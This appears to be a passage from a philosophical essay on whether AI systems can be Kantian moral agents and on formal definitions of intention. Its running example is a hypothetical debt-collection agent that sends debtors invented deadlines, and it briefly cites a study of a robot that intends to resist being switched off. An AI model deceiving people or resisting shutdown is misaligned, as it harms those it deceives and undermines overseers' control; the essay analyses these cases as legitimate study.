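These results concern the robot's manner, not whether people accept the Kantian verdicts. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments on rescue decisions that bear more directly on the meritorious principle. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. The preference reversed when all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame. If both rescues are permissible, the meritorious principle favours rescuing the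 two people in every version, because the model does not represent who caused the accident.

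## The objection that a machine has no will, and the replies

Lindner and Bentzen let the modeller decide what goals a machine has. Many Kantians would object that a machine has no goals, because goals require a will and no machine has one. For Kant, a will is the ability to act on one's own idea of a law. Kantians disagree about which part of a will a computer lacks. Candidates include freedom, the power to bind oneself, the temptations that make duty a struggle, and the feeling of respect. Lacking any one of these might be enough to disqualify a machine, so each argument needs testing separately.

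### "It was programmed"

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, start from Kant's view that morality requires transcendental freedom, the power to begin a course of events that no earlier natural cause determines. They argue that an AI system could never have a free will because it only carries out commands that programmers have written into it. Its good behaviour is at best like the prudent merchant's fair prices, which conform to duty without coming from it.

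This description of AI fits a hand-written billing program, but it fits the debt-collection agent badly, since nobody wrote a command to invent a deadline. An objector could still reply that developers chose the training text and rewards that produced the agent's dispositions, and that the agent had no say in any of this. But much the same is true of people, who don't choose their genes, their parents or their first language. If causes outside an agent's control are enough to rule out a will, then a human clerk who invents a deadline has no will either, and Kant's ethics applies to no one.

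A critic might answer that upbringing differs from design, because nobody plans most people's characters, whereas a firm trains a system to serve the firm's purposes. This difference affects who else is to blame, but it doesn't seem to settle whether the agent acts freely. Suppose the owners of a dishonest collection agency raise their daughter to take over the business and teach her from childhood to invent deadlines. If she invents one as an adult, we blame her parents, but we normally blame her too, provided she could have asked herself whether it was right and stopped. Her responsibility depends on her present ability to reconsider her conduct, and the fact that a machine was programmed doesn't settle whether it has that ability.

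### Kant's own answer to determinism

Kant would not have accepted this reply as it stands. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he called it a "wretched subterfuge" to count an action as free because its causes lie inside the agent. By that standard, he wrote, a turnspit is free, because it turns the roast by itself once wound up.

Kant agreed with determinists about everything we can observe. If we knew enough about a person's character and circumstances, he wrote, we could predict their conduct as surely as an eclipse. But he held that causes and effects in time belong only to the world as it appears to us, so a person considered as a thing in itself, apart from time, can still be free. A lie may therefore be both the inevitable result of a bad upbringing and the liar's free act.

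Few philosophers today accept all of this, but even if it is true, it weakens Manna and Nath's argument. If human actions are as predictable in principle as eclipses, showing that natural causes determine a computer's output does not distinguish the computer from a person. Dieter Schönecker, a Kant scholar at the University of Siegen, still considers the argument from freedom quick and obvious. In *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by Kim and Schönecker (2022), he points out that adding randomness would not make a machine free, since Kant's freedom is lawful self-determination and not chance. A quantum computer is therefore no closer to having a will than a pocket calculator. That seems right, but physics governs brains as well as chips, so the argument still needs the premise that people, unlike computers, have a side that physics does not govern.

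Kant's evidence that people have such a side is our awareness that the moral law binds us, which he called a "fact of reason". From this awareness we infer that we must be able to obey the law. Each of us knows this awareness only in our own case and assumes that others have it because they are like us. A language model can write that it feels bound by duty, but this is poor evidence that it does, because it learned to write from the works of people who feel bound. A Kantian can fairly say that we have no good reason to regard a machine as free. Manna and Nath's "ever" is too strong, though, because on Kant's view no examination of a machine's workings could show that it isn't free.

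Kant also considered whether having a maker would destroy human freedom. He argued that if we were nothing more than our actions in time, then God, who made us, would be the real cause of what we do, and we would be thinking automata moved by an "alien hand." Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in another chapter of the same collection, apply that phrase to robots, whose moral rules would always come from somebody else. Kant avoided this conclusion about humans by arguing that God creates things in themselves and does not cause events in time. That argument does not cover engineers, who work in time. But parents and teachers also work in time, and Kant did not think they deprived children of a will.

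### Free will as a matter of explanation

Many philosophers would rather explain free will without things in themselves. List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an AI system could have free will in the same ordinary sense as a person. It must pursue goals based on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. The last condition means that without the relevant state, the system would not have acted as it did, and that with it, the system would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. Courts use a roughly similar standard, since a judge considers whether a defendant was sleepwalking but does not require them to have controlled everything that shaped their character.

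List answers the objection that a deterministic machine has no alternatives by distinguishing levels of description. If we specify every electrical state in the hardware that runs the debt-collection agent, only one email can follow. If we describe the agent more coarsely, by what it represents and what it is trying to achieve, several emails are compatible with that description, so the agent has options at this level. List argues that the same is true of people and their neurons, and that the coarser level is the one that matters for free will.

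List would attribute free will to a system only if explaining it as a chooser is clearly better than explaining it in some other way. A chess computer fails this test because a rule that assigns a move to each position describes it just as well. A thermostat also fails. With a sufficiently complex AI system, as with a person, explanations that leave out choice may become unworkable. Complexity alone is not enough, because List also requires that the explanation in terms of beliefs and goals be a good one. Nobody can explain a storm molecule by molecule, but explaining it by beliefs and goals is hopeless, and nobody thinks it chooses its path. List does not try to settle whether any existing system qualifies.

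List's reply to the claim that a deterministic machine can't choose is strong. Kant would probably have said that List had described only a complicated mechanism, not a free will. But a Kantian who agrees needs Kant's theory of things in themselves to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to people. Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites think free will is compatible with determinism, so for them the dispute about a Kantian machine must depend on something other than whether the machine is deterministic.

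List's account of free will also requires less than Kant's. He thinks great apes probably have free will, but he does not consider them morally responsible, because responsibility also requires moral cognition. An agent could meet his three conditions and still choose among emails purely by how much money each would bring in. To have a will in Kant's sense, an agent must also be able to act on a principle because it recognises the principle as a law.

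### Giving oneself the law

Benossi and Bernecker's objection centres on this requirement. They first dismiss two popular reasons for denying that robots could be moral agents. One is that robots have no emotional life, but psychopaths may be responsible for what they do despite lacking much of normal emotion, and babies are not responsible even though they have plenty of it. The other is that a robot could not have done otherwise, which they answer with a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has secretly fitted a device that will make Jones decide to do it if he seems about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, so the device never operates. He seems responsible for the killing even though he could not have avoided it.

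Benossi and Bernecker do accept the Kantian objection that robots lack autonomy, which for Kant means being subject only to laws that one gives oneself. They follow Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek's reading, on which people are the source of the moral law's authority over them but do not create its content. They argue that a robot can't give the law this authority because its rules come from outside, whether engineers wrote them or it learned them, and it follows them blindly instead of acting on its own idea of them.

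On the reading Benossi and Bernecker have chosen, autonomy depends on whether someone now accepts a rule as binding, not on where the rule came from. Most people learned from their parents not to lie, and they can still be autonomous in following that rule. The objection therefore depends on the claim that robots follow rules blindly. Benossi and Bernecker say that anything else is implausible, but they don't argue for it at length. The claim is obviously true of a billing program. A language-model agent, however, can state a rule, consider whether it applies and give reasons for keeping it, which does not look blind. It might still be blind if none of this text affects what the agent does next, and researchers have begun to test whether it does.

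Manna and Nath have a different, weaker argument about self-legislation. They claim that anyone who coded the categorical imperative would turn it into a hypothetical one, because programs consist of if-then commands that serve some goal. They confuse an "if" that specifies when a rule applies with an "if" that makes the rule depend on what someone wants. "If you have made a promise, keep it" is conditional in form, but Kant thought it binds people whatever they want. Likewise, "if a deadline is not in the file, do not state it" does not depend on the agent's wanting to be honest. The programmer may have written the command to serve a goal, such as pleasing customers, but this doesn't make the command hypothetical, just as legislators' goals don't turn statutes into advice.

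### A will with nothing to resist

Powers thought it an advantage that a machine would not suffer from weakness of will. Once it had worked out what it ought to do, it would do it. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, think this disqualifies it from being a moral agent. They argue that, for Kant, a moral agent feels an inclination, recognises that the moral law requires something else, and chooses the law. A machine has no needs or inclinations, so it never goes through this struggle. They conclude that it therefore has no will, and without a will it has no autonomy. They allow that a machine might learn some kind of practical reasoning, but still deny that this would make it a moral agent.

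Kant, however, believed that a will need not have inclinations to resist. He held that God has no inclinations and always wills what is good. Kant called this a holy will and said that "ought" does not apply to it, because it already wills what the law requires. Chakraborty and Bhuyan's argument would therefore deny God a will, which Kant did not intend. A machine's lack of inclinations shows at most that it would not be under duties in the way people are.

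A well-behaved machine need not have a holy will. Benossi and Bernecker point out that robots show something like inner conflict. A self-driving car may have one rule to protect life and another to keep the passengers comfortable, and these can conflict. The debt-collection agent's instructions can conflict in the same way. Such a system resembles a human will at least in that it can fail to conform to the moral law. But Kant defines inclination in terms of feeling and need, and a rule about comfort is not a need. If the critics deny that conflict between rules is real temptation, their case depends on feeling.

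### Whether respect has to be felt

Schönecker makes that case directly. Readers often take Kant to be a philosopher of pure reason with no room for feelings. Schönecker thinks this is a mistake, and his argument runs as follows:

1. For beings who can be tempted, the moral law is a command.
2. Such beings recognise that the command binds them through a feeling, which Kant calls respect.
3. Whoever has a feeling has an experience, so that there is something it is like to have it.
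4. There is nothing it is like to be a computer.
5. A computer therefore cannot recognise the moral law as binding, and so it has no practical reason.

Schönecker holds that we work out which actions are right by reason, using the universal-law test, rather than by feeling. A logic like Olson's or Singh's could therefore give the right verdicts, but he thinks the computer running it would not grasp the "must" in them.

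The second premise is a contested interpretation of Kant. He writes that what I recognise immediately as a law for me, I recognise with respect. But he also describes respect as the effect of the law on a person, which suggests that reason recognises the law and the feeling follows. If so, a being without the feeling might still recognise the law while lacking the usual human motive for obeying it.

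The fourth premise has a more serious problem. To support it, Schönecker uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like, so the physical facts had left something out. Schönecker says that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one. But the thought experiment supports only agnosticism about whether computers feel anything, because if Mary could not work out what seeing red is like from all the physical facts, we can hardly work out from all the physical facts about a computer that it feels nothing.

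Schönecker concedes that if minds evolved out of unconscious matter, a mind could in principle arise in a computer. He thinks this is very unlikely, because feeling seems to require great complexity and a computer is primitive compared with even a single living cell. He says we have no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. Present AI systems are much more complex than sewing machines, but nobody knows how much complexity feeling requires, or what kind, so the comparison hardly settles whether they could have minds.

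Schönecker also raises the problem of beings with holy wills, who obey the moral law without the feeling of respect. A computer that always followed its moral algorithm might seem to be in the same position. He replies that a holy being at least wills something, whereas a computer's states are not about anything and so cannot be acts of will. This objection is separate from the one about feeling, and functional definitions of intention are attempts to meet it.

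### Tonkens's challenge

Ryan Tonkens's *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009) discusses whether anyone should build a Kantian machine, even if engineers could overcome all these objections.

Tonkens saw a conflict between building a Kantian machine and what its makers want. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, quotes him as saying that the field aims "to create an ethical robot, not one who sometimes acts ethically". The military robot its makers want, for example, could not refuse a sound order to shoot. But Tonkens thought that a Kantian agent acts dutifully only if it could have done otherwise, so a machine that cannot disobey is not a Kantian agent. If the makers built a free machine instead, they would lose the assurance that it would always act ethically.

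Being able to do wrong is different from being likely to, so the conflict is milder than it seems. List, who dislikes alcohol, always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he is still free to order wine. A free machine might likewise be as dependable as the most honest clerk in a firm. Its makers would have to give up only the guarantee that it will never do wrong, which no developer of language models can offer anyway.

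Tonkens also argues that building the machine would violate Kant's ethics. People want moral machines for human purposes, so they would be creating a being with dignity merely as a means. They would also be hypocrites for requiring it to follow principles that forbade its creation. A machine that reasoned well would notice this and have to regard its own existence as "morally abhorrent".

This argument moves too quickly from "as a means" to "merely as a means". A couple may have a child partly because they will need help on the farm. Whether they use the child merely as a means depends on how they then treat the child, and most such parents do not regard their children merely as labour. Consent can't be the test of whether creating someone is permissible, because nobody consents to being born and the test would condemn every birth. The charge of hypocrisy depends on the claim that Kant's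 principles forbid creating the machine, so it fails if that claim fails. Tonkens has a stronger argument about how the machine would be treated after its creation. The machine would be entitled to respect and rights, and he assumed that machine ethicists did not want to grant them.

### White's reply

White accepts that consequence. He argues that we should grant rights to machines of the right kind, and that the mistake is wanting perfectly obedient ones. On his reading of Kant, an autonomous agent helps make the laws of an ideal community, which Kant called the kingdom of ends, and also lives under them. An agent has dignity because it identifies with the ends of this community, and White sees no reason why an agent would need a human body to do that.

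His answer to the charge of immorality is that if the makers act in good conscience, and leave the machine free to follow its own conscience and exist as an end in itself, then they have not used it merely as a means and the machine has no cause for self-disgust. The makers' good conscience is weak support for this conclusion, since slave owners have also had clear consciences. The machine's freedom to live as an end is the condition that matters, and it would limit what the makers could use the machine for. A debt-collection agent with that freedom could decline to collect debts. Benossi and Bernecker note that if robots were moral persons, we could no longer make them sacrifice themselves to save human lives, which is one of the things we want robots for.

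White also claims, drawing on a 1974 argument by Laszlo Versenyi, that building Kantian machines may be a duty. He reasons that Kant told people to develop their talents and to promote moral ends. If we have a talent for making beings who would promote those ends, we should use it. But Kant's duty to develop one's talents is loose and lets people choose which ones to develop, so an engineer who takes up the violin instead of robotics has done nothing wrong. Benossi and Bernecker argue, by contrast, that preventing robots from becoming moral persons is permissible, because we can both conceive and will a world in which people do so. Their argument assumes that robots now lack even the needs and desires of animals, so someone who already suspected a machine of having a will could not rely on it.

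Versenyi conceded that no Kantian machine could be perfectly safe, because it would have to know what was good or bad for people in every conceivable situation. At best, it could be made morally like a human being. White therefore escapes Tonkens's dilemma by giving up one of the goals Tonkens attributed to machine ethicists. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a firm that needs its emails to be honest soon.

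### Alignment without a will

Another reply grants that machines have no will. Oluwaseun Sanwoolu (2025) takes this position and argues that a system can be aligned with Kant's principle, meaning that its conduct fits the principle, without being a moral agent. But fitting conduct to a principle takes judgment, such as recognizing that a remark about Friday amounts to a false promise or that a hypnotized driver hasn't really agreed. Sanwoolu suggests that transformer models supply a functional equivalent of this practical judgment.

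Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. As a transformer processes a text, it repeatedly calculates how much each piece should influence its representation of the others. The word "deadline" therefore affects the model differently in a letter about a real court date than in a letter about an imaginary one, if the rest of the text reveals the difference. Programmers don't have to list the relevant features in advance.

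Kant seems to have a reply. He argued that judgment cannot consist in following rules, because one would need a further rule to determine when each rule applied, and so on without end. At some point one must simply see that the case falls under the rule, which he called a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. One could conclude that computers, having only rules, have no judgment. Schönecker, though sceptical of thinking machines, considered this argument and declined to defend it. He asked what a judgment that follows no rule could rest on, since it should not rest on chance. It may rest on a quick, unconscious weighing of considerations, which could follow rules unknown to the person judging. This comes close to describing what a transformer does, so Sanwoolu's argument is stronger on this point.

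The equivalence is too narrow, however. Recognising that an email would be deceptive is different from refraining from sending it for that reason. A person with excellent judgment but no scruples can use that judgment to deceive people more effectively. In Kant's sense, an agent uses practical judgment to decide what to do, connecting a principle it holds with an action it takes. A transformer that classifies cases correctly has only part of this ability. To claim the rest, one would have to show that its classifications control its conduct, even when a lie would earn a higher reward.

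Sanwoolu's position also changes what it can mean for a system to be aligned with Kantian ethics. If the system has no maxim, any maxim that passes the universal-law test belongs to an observer or a developer. Like Kant's prudent merchant, the system can then act in accordance with duty but not from duty, although the merchant did have a maxim of his own. That may be enough for a debtor to receive honest letters, but it means giving up the claim that anything in the system respects her.

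### Rightful machines

Wright can make that loss look harmless by using a distinction from Kant's later moral philosophy between duties of virtue and duties of right. Duties of virtue concern the ends people adopt, such as other people's happiness, and nobody may force anyone to fulfil them. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, and a state may enforce them. Under Kant's principle of right, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law, whatever the agent's reason for doing it.

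Wright proposes that engineers build machines to fulfil duties of right, not duties of virtue. Such a machine needs no motive, so the objection that it lacks a will no longer matters. If machines one day acquired wills, controls that enforced these duties might not wrong them, since the state is already entitled to enforce the same duties against people. Tonkens's worry about coercing a free being into virtue would not arise. The proposal would also keep machines from imposing popular prejudices. In an online experiment, millions of people said whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and they tended to favour people of high status over people of low status. Wright thinks that a car built to act on such preferences would be an immoral machine.

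According to Kant, private reasoning cannot settle what people's rights are in disputed cases, because no individual has the authority to decide for everyone else, so legislatures and courts are needed. This gives Wright an answer to a problem with Powers's coherent machine, which had no way to determine which of two conflicting maxims to give up. Suppose one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of a military base, and someone puts up a stop sign in front of the base. A rightful machine should be able to represent the conflict but should not resolve it on its own. A public authority has to change one of the rules, and Wright favours a logic of belief revision because it makes such changes explicit.

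Strictly speaking, a machine without a will cannot have duties of right either, since Kant imputes actions only to persons. Some writers infer that moral limits of this kind do not bind robots at all. Wright's proposal holds up fairly well against this objection, because a standard for outward conduct alone can apply to anything with outward effects, as a building code applies to a wall.

Requiring a machine only to be rightful puts no limits on what it does within the law. Suppose the debt-collection agent finds that a widow pays fastest if it writes to her on the anniversary of her husband's death. Each letter is accurate, polite and, let us assume, lawful, so a rightful machine may send it. Most Kantians would want to say that a clerk who did this was using the widow's grief to get money out of her, and that this is an offence against her humanity even if no court would hear the case.

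### The mere-means test without a motive

Wright's scheme keeps part of the prohibition on using people merely as means. In one version of the trolley problem, a large man stands on a footbridge, and pushing him into the path of a runaway trolley would save five people. Wright says that pushing him would violate the man's right not to be coerced to die in order to aid others. This is nearly the same as the mere-means test, put in legal terms. The right protects the man whatever the pusher's motive and would also protect him from a robot.

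How much else can be kept once motive is dropped depends on what makes using a person "mere" use. If the fault is only that the person did not consent, a legal rule can prohibit it, as laws against theft, fraud and assault already do. On Kleingeld's account, the fault lies in the agent's principles, which cannot be identified by any standard of outward conduct. In her example, a rescuer who revives a jogger for the sake of fame meets every such standard. Anyone who drops motive must therefore either adopt a different account of mere use or stop claiming to test for it.

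Setting motive aside still leaves the question of intention. A clerk may invent a deadline out of greed or out of loyalty to the firm, but either way the clerk intends the debtor to believe something false. Contract law can ignore why people keep their agreements, but fraud generally requires an intent to deceive, and Wright describes the trolley driver's legal duty as one not to kill someone intentionally. Kerstein's condition for using a person at all also requires intention. A rightful machine could be forbidden to send false deadlines without anyone settling what it intends. But to say that it defrauded or used the debtor, one would still need to know whether it meant her to believe the email.

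## Definitions of intention that a machine could satisfy

Several computer scientists have defined intention using only what an agent can choose, what each choice would cause and how much the agent values the results. Their definitions do not require a will or a feeling of respect, so a machine could satisfy them even if Schönecker and the other critics are right about what machines lack.

### Losing the reason to act

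Most of these definitions rest on the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to act were that outcome certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob knows that the car will burn, but he would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy it. He would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He therefore intends to get the payout but not to destroy the car.

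Suppose the debt-collection agent can send the email with the false deadline or stay silent. Sending it lowers the agent's utility by 1, and payment raises it by 10. The debtor pays only if she believes the email. Believing it also distresses her, but her distress affects neither whether she pays nor the agent's utility. Sending then has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9 and silence has a utility of 0, so the agent sends the email.

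Suppose an agent sends an email instead of staying silent. To test whether it intends a particular result, we hold that result fixed at what it would be if the agent sent the email. If staying silent is then at least as good as sending, the agent intends that result.

| Result fixed in advance | Value of sending | Value of silence | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | – |
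| She pays | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| She believes the deadline | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| She is distressed | 9 | 0 | No |

If her belief is fixed, silence is worth 10, because a debtor who already believes in the deadline will pay without an email. The agent thus intends her false belief as a means, since the belief is worth nothing to it apart from the payment. If she paid because of her distress, fixing the distress would also make silence worth 10, and the agent would intend the distress too. Ward and colleagues reach a similar result for a robot that has to stop people from switching it off before it fetches coffee. The robot intends to resist them, although nobody gave it that goal.

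The agent can intend to be paid even if the email is unlikely to work. If one debtor in five believes it, sending is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If the payments were fixed at what the email would have produced, staying silent would be worth 2, so the agent still intends to be paid. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, wanted any definition to allow for intending an unlikely result, because otherwise people could freely commit crimes that were unlikely to succeed.

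### The two formal definitions

Ward and colleagues built on an earlier definition by a computer scientist and a cognitive scientist, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In their framework, an agent's beliefs are a set of causal models with a probability for each, and its values are a utility function, which gives a number to every way things could turn out. An agent that does action a intends to affect a set of variables O if some set O′, which contains O, meets two conditions:

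- (a) EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would leave it), where a′ ranges over REF(a)
- (b) No smaller set within O′ satisfies (a).

EU is expected utility, the probability-weighted average of utility. REF(a), the reference set, contains the alternatives we compare the action with. In the debt case, O′ can be the payment alone or the belief alone, and condition (a) is then 9 ≤ 10.

O′ may have to be larger than O because agents can have several reasons. Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. Fixing Rufus's death alone does not stop him, since he still wants Sibella dead, so we have to fix both deaths to show that he intends each. Condition (b) excludes by-products. Fixing the debtor's payment and her distress together also makes silence worth 10, but fixing the payment alone is enough, so the distress does not count as intended.

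This definition identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which outcomes it intends. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to affect the corresponding variable, thinks the outcome is possible, and thinks no other possible value of that variable would be better.

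Ward and colleagues found a fault in this addition. A video app's recommender system benefits when the user keeps watching, so it shows addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which benefits the system even more, but the system cannot influence whether this happens. The earlier definition wrongly implies that the system intends the user to "watch" while asleep but does not intend the watching that its videos cause.

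Their own definition fixes outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting is one way the chance factors can turn out. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome if, for some alternative policy π̂:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in the settings W as π would leave it]

Y is a set of variables that includes the intended one, W gives the settings in which each of them is fixed, and both must be as small as possible. Suppose half the debtors have already arranged to pay on Thursday, and the agent can't tell which half. Sending is still worth 9, but silence is now worth 5. Fixing the payments of those who would otherwise not pay raises the value of silence to 10, while fixing the others changes nothing. The agent therefore intends the payments that its email brings about, but not those that were coming anyway. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that an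 agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

### How much depends on the modeller

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what an agent counts as intending depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the loop. If the model has one variable for hitting him and another for his death, an agent who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, the agent intends to kill him. They think the second model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

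The same choice arises with the debtor. A modeller who uses a single variable for "alarmed by the deadline", instead of separate variables for belief and distress, will find that the agent intends her alarm. The right model presumably matches how the agent represents the situation, but a language model's representation may be hard to discover.

The definition can also fail to count an end as intended if the agent values the means for its own sake. Suppose training has made the agent value persuading people, so that her belief is worth 10 to it, on top of the 10 for payment. Sending is now worth 19. Fixing the payment makes silence worth only 10, while fixing the belief makes silence worth 20, more than sending. The belief alone is enough to make silence the better choice, so by condition (b) the agent does not intend to be paid, although it wants the money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss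 the same problem with a student who values both good grades and the job they lead to. They solve it by adding a separate variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, and adding one for the agent's persuasion score would work here.

The choice of reference set can also make the definition give the wrong result. Suppose the agent could invent a deadline of Thursday or Friday, and both would work equally well. If the reference set for the Friday email includes the Thursday one, condition (a) already holds with nothing fixed, because 9 ≤ 9. No larger set is then minimal, so the definition implies that the agent intends nothing by its lie. Comparing the email only with silence restores the sensible result that the agent does intend something. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this, since they let the modeller choose the reference set and suggest that doing nothing is often the natural comparison.

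These difficulties seem manageable, and dropping the guaranteed-outcome idea would be worse. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an agent with perfect information as intending to reach a set of states if its policy makes reaching them as likely as possible. If the only alternative is silence, sending the email makes both the debtor's payment and her distress as likely as possible, so the agent intends both. By the same definition, Bob intends to destroy Alice's car.

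Lawyers sometimes want to count foreseen side effects as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, warns that a narrow definition can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. Criminal law covers such cases with the notion of oblique intent. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance does not need the passengers to die, but a court may still treat their deaths as intended. Using this wider notion in the mere-means test would be a mistake, because a pilot who bombs soldiers does not use the bystanders as a means, even if their injuries are certain.

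### When nobody knows what the system values

All the calculations above start from a list of what the agent values, which doesn't exist for most trained systems. Ward and colleagues therefore also define behavioural intention, which an observer can test for just by changing the environment and watching what happens. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it behaves differently when the observer guarantees that outcome, and no smaller change by the observer would have had that effect.

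Their clearest example is a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of the program, it still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for running there, even though its trainers had rewarded it for getting the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, so it did intend to get the coin. By the same reasoning, rewarding a debt-collection system for money recovered doesn't show that the finished system intends to recover money.

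Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intention coincides with their earlier definition if the system always chooses the best policy under every such change and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. Real systems, including GPT-4, the language model on which they tried the method, satisfy these conditions only roughly at best. They also concede that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. A hand-written billing program that checks for payment before each letter will stop writing once payment is assured, so it seems to intend to be paid. However, it would send the same letter to a debtor who already believed she faced a deadline, so it does not intend her belief. This may be a reason to give more weight to a system's intentions about people's minds than to its intentions about money.

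A definition of intention that does not assume ideal choices would suit real systems better. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) offers one that allows for agents who are biased or have limited computing power. It links a causal model of what happens when the agent acts to a model of what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and treats the action as a response to what would have happened. For example, a person turns on the heater because the room would otherwise be cold.

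To find out why people smoke, one would change the pleasure and the lung damage separately. Smokers who act for pleasure would stop if smoking gave none, but would carry on if it left no tar. An experimenter could test the debt-collection agent similarly, by giving it some debtors who cannot be distressed and others who never believe emails. The basic version of the method assumes the agent knows how causes and effects are connected. Compagno and Zennaro would relax this assumption by taking account of the agent's own beliefs, and they note that *Intents in Actions* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2025) does so.

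Systems trained by reward are harder to fit into any of these definitions if they have no internal model of what their actions cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even these systems might intend things in a legal sense. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. A system that sends frightening letters because such letters brought in money during training could be said to act on a belief that they work. The paper admits that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. It probably does, because past success can explain an agent's habit even if the agent no longer has any idea what the habit is for.

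### Ends and means without a principle

If the debt-collection agent does intend the debtor's false belief as a means to payment, that seems to be enough for it to count as using her on Kerstein's account. But Kleingeld also requires general principles, which the definitions don't cover. Kant's borrower acts on a principle about what to do whenever he is short of money, while the calculation that produced 9 and 0 concerned one email to one debtor.

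Ward and colleagues come closer to a principle because they define the intention with which an agent chooses a whole policy. If the policy is to send false deadlines to all slow debtors, and the agent follows it to get the money, an observer can write down a maxim with a circumstance, an act and an end. This would be useful for logics such as Olson's, which need someone to supply the maxim. But the observer would still have formulated the principle. A system that calculated the value of each email separately, without any idea of a rule, could produce the same policy.

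Another difficulty is that the definitions may not be able to represent every kind of end. They do distinguish Kant's two merchants. If the prudent merchant's good name were safe whatever he did, he would overcharge the child, while the honest merchant would not. But suppose someone has promised to refund any child the merchant overcharges, so that the child ends up paying a fair price either way. If the honest merchant were only trying to bring about that result, he would have no reason to charge fairly. He would still refuse to overcharge, because he is unwilling to cheat a child even if someone else will refund the money.

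The definitions fit ends that an agent tries to produce, but under the Formula of Humanity, people are ends that one must not act against. A modeller could imitate this by giving cheating a value of −100. The merchant would then still cheat for a gain of 101, whereas Kant's perfect duty not to deceive forbids cheating however large the gain.

The definitions also miss some cases of using people. A bus passenger uses the driver, but he does not intentionally cause the driver to drive in Ward and colleagues' sense, because the bus would cross town without him. An agent that times its letters to a widow's grief may not cause any more grief than was already there. Under the definitions, it would count as intending her to pay but not as intending her to grieve. Kerstein's condition covers both cases because it does not require the agent to bring about the other person's participation.

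### Ascribed and original intention

A critic could accept all these calculations and still deny that the agent intends anything, on the grounds that "intends" is only our description of it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) defends this view of large language models. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet calls the person's kind of aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and argues that language models have only the derived kind.

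The argument is mainly about responsibility. According to Keshet, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to a course of action and regard what it does as its own, and this requires intrinsic intentionality. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This makes its output vary between runs, but random selection isn't choice, and nothing in the process commits the model to the result.

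Keshet is right about randomness, but this hardly affects the definitions above. A model set to always pick the most probable text might still send the false deadline only when the debtor would not otherwise pay. On these definitions, intention lies in how the choice depends on its expected results. Keshet's account of training is out of date. It describes models that learn to predict human text and never learn from their own, but developers now also train models by rewarding the better answers they produce. A system trained this way and then connected to an email account learns and acts partly through the effects of its own words.

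This does not show that a machine's states mean anything to it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the debate and find no strong evidence that present systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. They point out that people readily see intentions even in moving triangles and circles, so the impression that a machine means something is poor evidence that it does. They also discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, a chess program's moves are easier to predict by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its code. Freire and colleagues consider the strategy useful but think it implies nothing about whether the program really has beliefs or desires, and Keshet agrees.

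Dennett held that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs. He also held that human intentionality is no more original than a machine's, because natural selection designed our brains for purposes that were not ours. The second claim is a good reply to the objection that a machine's goals come from its makers. The first is harder to accept, because it would credit the chess program with desires, if only limited ones.

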